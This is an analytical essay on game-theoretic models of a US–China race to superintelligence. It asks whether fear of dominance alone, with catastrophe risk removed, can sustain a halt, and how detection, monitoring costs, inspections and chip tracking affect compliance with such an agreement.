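Governments can be too optimistic about their chances. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites earlier research on rival states that both overrate their chances of winning a conflict. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about the balance of power. Trump insists that the United States is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so".

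Suppose Washington puts its chance of winning at 70 percent and Beijing puts its own at 65 percent. If each refuses a halt whenever it thinks its chance is above 60 percent, both refuse, although at least one must be wrong. The rule that at most one state can prefer the race no longer applies, because it depends on governments agreeing about the odds.

Doubt about who is ahead can make a leader more willing to accept a halt. Suppose the country that is ahead has an 80 percent chance of winning and the other has 20 percent. A government that is certain it is ahead refuses a halt. If it is only 60 percent sure, it puts its chance of winning at 56 percent (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20) and accepts. A rival with the same doubts puts its own chance at 44 percent, up from 20, but still accepts.

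Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain, but their model doesn't include it. The model does include uncertainty about the technology, which makes a lead less valuable because the country behind may get lucky. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73 percent chance of winning when technological uncertainty is 0.1, 62 percent when it is 0.2, and 58 percent when it is 0.3. With a threshold of 60 percent, the increase from 0.2 to 0.3 would be enough to change the leader's mind.

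Doubt about who would win increases support for a halt only if countries need a better than even chance of winning before they prefer to race. In a race between two countries, doubt moves both sides' estimates of their own chances toward 50 percent. If they expect a generous winner and would race at any chance above 20 percent, both will want to race. A country that knew it had only a 10 percent chance would have preferred a halt, so in this case doubt reduces support.

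Uncertainty about who is ahead can also speed up a race when the rivals can't agree to stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the first atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. The American government couldn't arrange a mutual halt with Germany in the middle of a war, so not knowing who was ahead was a reason to go faster.

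More accurate measurements of states' AI capabilities could raise or lower support for a halt. They could show an overconfident rival that it is losing, which gives it a reason to join one, but they could also show the leader that it is winning by more than it thought, which gives it less reason to join. In the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, such information has similarly mixed effects on the risk of a disaster. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and neglect safety in order to win.

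If the race becomes more one-sided as it goes on, the best time to ask the leader for a halt is early. Forethought finds that the joint gains from a sharing deal are greatest when the odds are even and almost disappear once one side is sure to win. Similarly, today's lead of several months leaves doubt about who will reach superintelligence first, but a leader whose AI had begun to pull away would have much less to fear from carrying on.

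### Whose restraint makes a difference

In the first example, where defeat is worth 0, the leader would lose 10 points by accepting a halt. The near rival would gain 35 and the middle power 59. If a few middle powers could each transfer a small part of their gain to the leader, they could make up its loss and still be far better off.

A middle power that gives up its 1 percent chance of winning is still about as likely to be dominated. The near rival's restraint matters more, but if it stops alone, it only makes the leader's victory more certain. A halt requires both the rival and the leader to stop, and in this example the leader doesn't want to. The states with the most reason to want a halt therefore achieve the least by holding back themselves. They would have to pay or pressure the leader to stop, and each would be tempted to leave that to the others.

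## Two-country race models with the catastrophe removed

Most published models of the race to advanced AI have two competitors and a catastrophe that would hurt both. The risk of catastrophe usually gives them their reason to hold back. Setting its harm or probability to zero leaves only the wish to win and the fear of losing, and so tests whether that fear alone can support restraint.

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another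 team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity is the closest thing in this model to fear of dominance, and it makes the teams more reckless. Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and capability varies as widely as safety does. Both choose complete safety at an enmity of 0.5, but at an enmity of 1 they choose a safety level of 0.5, which creates an even chance of disaster. If neglecting safety were harmless, both would drop it to 0 at any enmity above 0, since that could only improve their chances of winning. The model doesn't let either team choose not to build, so a frightened team can respond only by going faster.

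### Going faster for the same prize

Abraham and colleagues model two countries racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Exactly one country will build it. That country receives A and the other receives B. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing risks. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both countries lose c if either accelerates. The table gives one country's expected payoffs, and the other's follow the same pattern.

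| Who accelerates | Its chance of being first | Its average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither country** | 50 percent | (A + B) / 2 |
| **Only this country** | 1 − x | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| **Only its rival** | x | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Both countries** | 50 percent | (A + B) / 2 − c |

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better odds and loses c. If the gain is bigger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is bigger, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

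For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its average winnings from 60 to 76, before subtracting c, so restraint is stable only if c is above 16. If c is 0, the payoffs are:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 44, 76 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 76, 44 | 60, 60 |

The two countries' payoffs add up to 120 in every cell, so the game is constant-sum. Both countries accelerate and get 60 each, the same as if neither had. An agreement to go slower would fail, but neither country would have gained from it anyway. Abraham and colleagues list the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma in their appendix. One is that both countries do better when neither accelerates than when both do, which is true only if c is above 0.

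Restraint is harder to sustain when defeat is worse. Suppose B falls from 20 to −100 because the loser now expects to lose its independence. The gain from accelerating alone rises from 16 to 40, so restraint is stable only if c is above 40. Going slower doesn't protect the loser, because one country still wins, and each has a 50 percent chance of ending up with −100 whether both accelerate or both go slower.

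### Other costs of racing

Besides loss of control, Abraham and colleagues include in c the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, cyberweapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that could lead to war. Setting aside loss of control therefore makes c smaller, but not necessarily 0.

Suppose a war would lower each country's payoff by 160, twice the difference between winning and losing in the first example. Restraint would then be stable if accelerating raised the chance of war by more than 10 percentage points. If a war would lower each payoff by 800, the threshold would be 2 points. Many governments would probably rate a nuclear war as at least that bad compared with coming second.

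Fear of dominance could support restraint indirectly, because a country has a reason to slow down if a frightened rival might attack it. Misuse also threatens both countries, but it would be a reason for restraint even if neither feared the other.

A race can also be expensive while it lasts. In a second version of the model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose their pace over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI, and both countries then collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. If c is 0 and each country has to stick to one pace throughout, both keep to the baseline when

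C − F > ((1 − p) / p) × (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Here C is each country's interim return per round if both go slowly, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. Suppose p is 0.9, so that nine rounds pass without AGI on average. If C is 5 and F is 3, a country that accelerates alone gives up 18 over the whole race and gains only 16 from better odds of winning. Both countries therefore hold back, even with no catastrophe in the model.

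If the countries can react to each other, restraint can survive even when accelerating alone brings a short-term gain. Suppose they agree to go slowly, and both will accelerate for good if either breaks the agreement. Mutual restraint gives each country 5 a round, a mutual race gives each 3, and a country that accelerates alone gets 6. With p at 0.9, a country expects 105 in total from keeping the agreement and about 91 from breaking it. When AGI is closer and p is only 0.5, it expects 65 from keeping the agreement and 72.5 from breaking it, so it does better by breaking the agreement.

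This kind of cooperation works because racing wastes money, but fear of dominance makes cooperation harder to sustain. If B is −100, accelerating improves a country's prospects by 40, so a cost of 18 no longer deters it. Racing also may not waste money, since a company that builds better models sooner may earn more from them. Those interim returns would then be another reason to accelerate.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China. It starts with a single round in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other. It then adds repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Of the three, the wonder weapons come closest to representing a fear of dominance.

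Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) and proliferation. Misuse and proliferation would still be dangers if every AI obeyed its owner, so the two states might cooperate even without a risk of losing control of AI. But both would have to believe that these dangers outweigh the advantage of winning.

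### A pause that still has a winner

Roussel and colleagues let each of two states race or pause. A state that races has a safety level, s, of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At a W of 1, the winner takes everything. C now stands for the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on the same scale. State i, facing state j, expects

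P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

Racing makes a state more likely to win and more likely to cause a catastrophe. If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

P is a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, σ measures uncertainty about the technology, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, two equally capable states both need C to be at least about 1.6, which means each has to think an uncontrolled superintelligence is over one and a half times as bad as winning is good.

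If one state has a capability lead of 0.2, it has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. Its threshold falls to about −0.4, while the laggard's rises to about 3.6. The laggard's threshold is higher because racing while the leader pauses would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Racing while the laggard pauses would raise the leader's chance only from 88 to 97 percent, and would risk spoiling a victory it could probably have had safely.

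A state must also decide what to do if its rival is racing, which gives a second set of thresholds. The two sets together produce four possible "worlds", each with its own stable outcomes. The values of C below follow from the formulas in the paper's appendix.

| World | Stable outcome | C when states are equal | C when the lead is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
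| **Trust** | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| **Subversion** | Leader pauses, laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Setting C to 0 does not remove the catastrophe, because a racing state that loses control still forfeits the 1 it would have got for winning. This is why the leader can have a threshold below 0. For the catastrophe to be harmless to a state that races against a pausing rival, C has to be −1, so that the state gets 1 whether or not it keeps control. The condition for pausing then fails for any W above 0, so each state races when the other pauses if winning is worth any more than losing.

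If the two states are equal and W is 1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, and without the catastrophe, racing has no downside. If both race, each again has a 50 percent chance. Their payoffs add up to 2 − W whatever they do, so the game is constant-sum, like the one in Abraham and colleagues' model when c is 0.

A larger winner's advantage (W) raises the thresholds. When the states are equal, the threshold is about 0.8 if W is 0.7 and 1.6 if W is 1. Greater fear of dominance therefore pushes both states towards racing. However, this result depends on the assumption that one state builds superintelligence even if both pause. Their chances of winning still add up to 100 percent, so the other state loses W.

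### Restraint backed by the threat of a race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a pause that really stops progress. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, and either can stop completely and restart later. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's improves. Both companies risk a disaster whenever the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, which progresses at a fixed speed g, measured as a share of the fastest possible pace of AI development.

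The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves so that AI doesn't get ahead of safety research. Which they can sustain depends on the disaster risk of a race, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize in a single number, the effective hazard. Their main results concern strategies that depend only on the current levels of each company's AI and of safety research. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint isn't an equilibrium. Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

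Removing the disaster sets the hazard to 0, which leaves racing as the only outcome. If the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3, a permanent race is worth 0.50 to each, compared with 0.40 for permanent pacing, because each company gains more from its own progress than it loses from its rival's.

A more damaging rivalry makes restraint easier to sustain in this model. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, the lower level falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and a small risk of disaster is enough to make pacing possible. The companies gain very little from racing together, so they give up little by slowing down. Roussel and colleagues get the opposite result because restraint in their model never prevents a defeat.

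The assumption that α is greater than β suits companies that sell to a growing market. A government afraid of domination might think its rival's progress harms it more than its own progress helps. Fudenberg and Koh's main model doesn't cover this case, but they prove a more general result that does. If the risk of disaster isn't too high, two competitors can sustain joint pacing exactly when each prefers it to a race. Each threatens to race forever if the other speeds up.

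The same reasoning works for a complete halt. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, the discount rate is 3 and there is no risk of disaster. A permanent halt is worth 0.33 to each state and a permanent race 0.25. A state that races while its rival never responds gets 0.50, and the rival gets 0.20. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so if the states had to choose once and for all, both would race. But if each can immediately see what the other is doing and respond, a state that breaks the halt starts a race and gets 0.25 instead of 0.33. Fear of the other's progress is then enough to sustain a halt, even without the risk of disaster.

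This result holds only if the rival quickly notices when the other company speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh also study companies that keep new models to themselves for a time before releasing them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain restraint. The reaction must also still matter when it comes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits change gradually, and the company that falls behind can always hurt the other by speeding up. If a short lead were enough to produce dominance, the rival might resume racing too late to make a difference.

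The ability to restart also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a race in which a company that stops can never restart. Each company keeps developing until the risk of disaster outweighs the proportional gain in profit from better technology. Without that risk, even a company with no competitors would never stop, because better technology always increases profit in the model. A company that has stopped also can't punish a rival that continues. States that wanted to restrain each other by threatening to race would therefore have to keep some ability to do so, but that ability would also make it easier to break the agreement.

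### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Researchers disagree about whether two countries that agreed not to build superintelligence would be tempted to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or would be content to hold back as long as the other did, as in a trust dilemma.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two writers who think the temptation would be very strong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects any arms control arrangement to be unstable because a country could too easily break out of it and race to a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which a country can keep as a deterrent without ever firing them. He argues that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. He thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above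 50 percent.

The post replies with a model in which a halt is worth 0, winning is worth W, and losing control of the AI is worth D, a large negative number. A country that builds while the other holds back wins unless it loses control. Cheating is therefore a bad idea when

chance of losing control > W / (W + |D|)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of losing control is enough to make the country prefer to keep the agreement as long as the other country does. The game is then a trust dilemma.

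The payoff for losing the race doesn't appear in this condition. The author uses this against Ash, since it means fear of losing can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear can't turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma either. A country deciding whether to cheat on a rival that is holding back compares the halt with its own victory, not with its own defeat. If there is no chance of losing control, the country expects W from cheating and 0 from keeping the agreement, so it cheats.

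A race in which nobody can lose control of the AI may still leave both sides worse off. The post gives the example of a nuclear arms race in which building weapons costs 1, and a country with weapons can take 2 from one without them. If neither builds, each gets 0. If both build, each gets −1. If only one builds, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. Both countries would gain from an agreement not to build, but each would also gain by breaking it. A superintelligence race with high costs and no catastrophe would have the same structure unless racing cost more than winning was worth.

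Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also doubts that AI is clearly an arms race, arguing that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Her argument applies here only if a government has some reason other than loss of control to expect that winning would be bad for it. Katzke and Futerman suggest two such reasons, war and the concentration of power at home. In their model, mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone only 2. Without the risk of losing control, racing alone must be worth more than 2, but their argument holds only if it is still worth less than 10.

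War could keep it below 10. Katzke and Futerman argue that China and Russia would see a project capable of breaking nuclear deterrence as a threat to their survival. Either might attack American data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game of an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

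Suppose a halt is worth 60 to a country, victory 100 and war −100. If racing while the rival halts leads either to victory or to war, it is worse than the halt when the chance of war is above 20 percent. If the rival would only destroy some data centers, leaving the country with an outcome worth 40, racing is worse than the halt only when the chance of an attack is above 67 percent. The threat of attack could therefore remove the temptation to cheat, but only if an attack was likely or would mean a terrible war.

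A rival can't attack a project it doesn't know about, so the risk of war discourages open racing more than secret racing. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy would probably fail, because rivals would detect a superintelligence project from its energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and the movements of researchers. If they are wrong, a cheating country could hope to win before anyone had a reason to attack.

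Concentration of power at home is a weaker reason for a halt. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people controlling a superintelligence, whether they ran a company or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. This would make a coup much more likely and could end liberal democracy in the United States. But they also assume that states care above all about their own survival, and a state can survive the end of its democracy. The danger therefore affects the decision only if the people making it value democracy or expect someone else to control the AI. A president or party leader who expected to control it personally might welcome that power, while one who feared being overthrown by the project's managers would have a selfish reason to prefer a halt, in Beijing as well as in Washington.

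Even if war and domestic danger still make mutual restraint the best outcome, the countries would need to trust each other much more than in the original model. Suppose that, without loss of control, racing alone is worth 9 and a mutual race is worth 4 instead of 1, while mutual restraint stays at 10 and holding back alone stays at 0. Each country should then hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 80 percent likely to do the same. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the threshold is only 11 percent.

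A country's ambitions also affect which game it is in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the most important benefit of racing, preventing an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage, is an equally good reason to cooperate. This is a good reason to prefer a halt to a race, but it doesn't rule out cheating, because a country that breaks the halt and wins also denies its adversary that advantage. If the country cares almost entirely about safety, it might value victory at 100 and a halt at 95, and a 2.5 percent chance of war would be enough to deter it from cheating. If it wants the power that comes with victory and values a halt at only 60, the chance has to be 20 percent. A country motivated only by fear is therefore likely to face a trust dilemma, while one that also wants to dominate is more likely to face a prisoner's dilemma.

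### Adding a halt in which nobody wins

The models in Armstrong et al., Abraham et al., and Roussel et al. all assume that somebody wins even when everyone shows restraint, so we can't use them to determine whether fear of dominance would lead states to support a halt that prevented anyone from winning.

Adding such a halt gives both countries something to gain. Suppose a halt is worth 60, victory 100 and defeat 0, and that each country has an even chance of winning a race. If only one country builds, it is certain to win.

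| | Country 2: halts | Country 2: builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: halts** | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| **Country 1: builds** | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would gain 10 by agreeing to a halt, but it could gain another 40 by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. If defeat is instead worth −100, the race is worth 0 on average, so each country gains 60 from a halt. Greater fear of dominance therefore makes both countries much keener to sign, but it doesn't change how much they would gain by cheating, which is still 40 because victory and the halt are worth the same as before.

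The published models also leave out middle powers, which aren't tempted by the payoff of 40 because they couldn't win the race. The leader and its near rival are tempted, and fear of dominance doesn't make either of them less so.

Penalties could reduce the temptation to build alone. If a country that does so can expect sanctions or an attack that would cut its payoff from 100 to 50, it does better to keep the halt as long as the other country does. But the other country might cheat. If defeat is worth 0, a country should hold back only when it is more than 83 percent sure that the other will, and if defeat is worth −100, that threshold rises to 91 percent. A country that fears domination more therefore gains more from a halt that works, but also needs stronger proof that the other side is complying.

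## Keeping an agreement once it is signed

A government that signs an agreement to halt out of fear may still be tempted to break it and build superintelligence first. Whether it complies depends on how likely others are to catch it cheating, and on what happens if they do.

Take the values used earlier, with victory worth 100, a halt 60 and defeat 0. Assume that a secret project wins if nobody discovers it in time, and that discovery ends the halt and restarts the race. A near rival with a 25 percent chance of winning expects 25 from that race. If d is the chance of detection, cheating is worth

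100(1 − d) + 25d = 100 − 75d

Keeping the agreement is worth 60, so the near rival complies if d is at least about 53 percent.

A leader with a 70 percent chance of winning the resumed race gets 100 − 30d from cheating, where d is the chance of detection. Even if detection is certain, cheating yields 70, more than the 60 from complying, so the leader won't comply at any d. It could also withdraw and race openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that ways of detecting hidden violations don't prevent open ones. Its proposed coalition would respond to open violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If sanctions cut the leader's payoff from a resumed race to 50, the leader would comply when d was at least 80 percent.

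A middle power gives up nothing by complying, since it couldn't build superintelligence anyway. It could still break the agreement on someone else's behalf, for example by taking money to hide another country's chips, but doing so would help bring about the dominance it fears.

In this model, fear of dominance makes an agreement easier to keep, because losing the resumed race becomes a harsher punishment for cheating. The table shows how likely detection must be for each state to comply.

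| | Defeat worth 0 | Defeat worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Never complies | 67% |
| **Near rival** | 53% | 27% |

So a frightened state needs less watching, although, as the two-country games showed, it also needs more proof that everyone else is complying.

Detection also has to come early. If defeat is worth 0 and the near rival's secret work has raised its chance of winning from 25 to 40 percent by the time it is caught, the chance of detection needed to deter it, d, rises from 53 to 67 percent. If its chance of winning has risen above 60 percent by then, it will cheat even if it is sure to get caught.

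### A deadline that moves closer

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a country has to respond to a secret advance. In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind it both pause, and then the follower secretly starts again. At first, about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from picking up what the leader has already worked out. As the gap closes, there is less left to pick up, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, not six. The response window is those 12 months minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program.

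The window shrinks even while both countries obey the agreement, because they keep installing chips during the pause. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips with which to close the same visible gap in capability. It needs 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

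For the near rival above, a 53 percent chance of detection within 12 months means that inspectors must take no more than about 16 months, on average, to find a secret project. Two years into the pause, that average would have to fall to about seven and a half months.

Faster detection costs more, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. If the two countries have the same payoffs and costs, Gan's condition for a supportable agreement is

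ξ / w ≤ (C − R) / η, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

The left side is the amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most monitoring a country will pay for. C is the value of mutual restraint, R is the value of a race, and T is the value of a secret advance that nobody responds to. The variable w is the shorter of the two countries' response windows, in months. Monitoring is measured as the number of findings expected per month if there is something to find, and η is the price of one unit.

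Gan sets T at 3.2, C at 2.5, R at 1 and η at 27, which means the window has to be at least 6.9 months. The follower's window falls below that 18.9 months into the pause. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The date moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| **Main example** | 18.9 |
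| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never supportable |
| **The leader needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **The follower has as much computing power as the leader** | Never supportable |

The main example falls well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan uses as a test case. But Gan chose these values to illustrate the argument, not to forecast exact dates.

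Gan's analysis depends heavily on treating being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the same example, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting. If dominance requires finishing first, cheating wouldn't give it to the follower. Most governments have more to fear from cheating by the leader, for which Gan simply assumes a 12-month window. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement could expire after 12.4 months.

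Limiting the supply of chips would give the parties to an agreement more time. But in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and find caps on chip production in only two.

### Taking out the catastrophe

The window shrinks because chips accumulate, whether or not there is a risk of losing control of AI. But that risk does affect how much countries are willing to pay for monitoring. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from avoiding the cost of a race.

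If the risk of catastrophe is zero, Gan's formulas give payoffs of 4.2 for an unanswered advance, 2.8 for mutual restraint and 2.2 for a race. The gain from cooperating drops to 0.6, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 32 to 70 percent. The window would have to be 54 months long, but it is 12 months at the start. For an agreement to begin, monitoring would have to cost less than a quarter of what Gan assumes.

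Gan's proposal that both countries do the same amount of safety research doesn't help either. It extends the main example to month 25.5, but it does so by making a catastrophe less likely. The threat to restart does become more believable, because a leader that isn't worried about catastrophe would restart at once if the other country cheated. When Gan puts the risk of catastrophe from a race at 80 percent, then for the first six months of the pause the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than race against it.

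Fear of dominance has no effect in Gan's formulas, because half of the control over the future is worth exactly half as much as all of it. Each side therefore expects as much control from a race at even odds as from an equal split. A government that dreads defeat would rate the race lower, which could make up the missing 0.9. If each country has an even chance of losing and rates defeat 1.8 points lower than Gan does, the gain from cooperating is back at 1.5. The agreement can then begin, but it runs out within a month. If each country rates defeat 4 points lower, and so dreads losing as much as it values full control (worth 4 in the example), the agreement lasts about 30 months.

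Fear of dominance can therefore sustain a fairly long pause, but only if the fear is strong and both countries feel it. A country that is ahead and expects to win feels less of it.

### Giving a cheater the smallest head start

An agreement can also hold because cheating brings too little advantage. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study tamper-resistant processors that would sit alongside AI chips and either prove what the chips have been doing or block forbidden work. In their model a halt is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Two states keep the agreement when

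U × (1 − P) × F < 1

A state has reason to keep an agreement if it expects to do better that way than by defecting first and starting a race. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, and the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is then the better choice if the first state to defect would have less than a 74 percent chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe.

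P covers a great-power war and catastrophic misuse as well as loss of control. If all three are set to zero, F has to be below 67 percent. If winning is worth 100 and a halt 60, as in the example above, U is 1.67 and the limit is 60 percent. The leader in that example is over the limit before it gains any head start. If winning is worth more than twice as much as a halt, even an evenly matched state will defect.

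By this reasoning, the most stable agreement is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think this favors chips that only report what they are doing over chips that enforce the rules. A state that found a way around the enforcement could race ahead while its rival was still working out how to unlock its own chips. With reporting alone, the rival could respond as soon as it saw the violation. Enforcement would be better if a very short breach could bring dominance, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could gain dominance in the few hours before others noticed.

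### Inspections that reveal too much

States have to let inspectors in for an agreement to work, and that can be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

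Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off between transparency and security is a bigger obstacle than the temptation to cheat. They find that if inspections could reveal compliance and nothing else, two states could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would be no better off militarily than if there had never been a deal, and both sides would lose the savings from not arming.

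This is consistent with the example of a leader that cheats even when detection is certain, because Coe and Vaynman allow one state to make concessions in return for the other's restraint and the example does not. Under perfect monitoring, the leader in the example would comply if the others gave it something worth more than the 10 points it loses by accepting a halt.

Iraq illustrates the trade-off between letting other countries verify an agreement and protecting a government from its enemies. By 1996 it had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction and no longer had any of the weapons. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Without those inspections, other countries could not be sure that the programs had ended, and this uncertainty contributed to the war in 2003.

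China might worry about AI inspections for similar reasons. An accurate list of its data centers would help inspectors, but it would also give an attacker a list of targets. The more a government fears American dominance, the less it will want to show to anyone who might report to Washington. Fear of dominance may make a state more eager for a halt but less willing to accept the inspections it requires. Gan's monitoring costs don't include this danger.

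Some technologies make the trade-off worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy depend on them. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so nuclear inspectors have to go inside. States let them in partly because the inspectors learn little there about the rest of a country's forces. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to control, and the superpowers never agreed to ban them. The weapons could look like ordinary spacecraft, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspecting space systems might expose too much.

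Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of problems a "dead zone" and put AI in it. They suggest that states regulate how others use such technologies rather than what they build. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done. That could make the approach unworkable for superintelligence, because the damage might include the loss of any ability to respond.

### Could inspectors find a superintelligence project?

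Katzke and Futerman agree that states probably can't control AI in general, but they think a superintelligence project would be easier to control. It would need the largest data centers, full of recognizable AI chips, so inspectors could distinguish it from most civilian work. No army or economy would depend on superintelligence before anyone had built it. States could also protect their secrets by keeping military AI away from the data centers used for training.

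Large data centers also have innocent uses. Gan notes that AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this would be difficult to do from outside signs such as power use if a government was trying to deceive inspectors. They see more promise in limiting the data connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join the others in training a large model.

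Inspectors also have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government could probably do better. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Half a million hidden chips could be split among about 50 sites of that size, and Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in distributed training to let many sites work as one.

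New chips are easier to follow. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centers. They thought physical inspections could start immediately, but most other methods needed years of development.

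Secret research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines the algorithmic advances behind two well-known models and finds that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of them. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail at a large scale, so a serious project would eventually have to run bigger, more visible experiments. Until then, better algorithms could shorten the response window, just as extra chips do.

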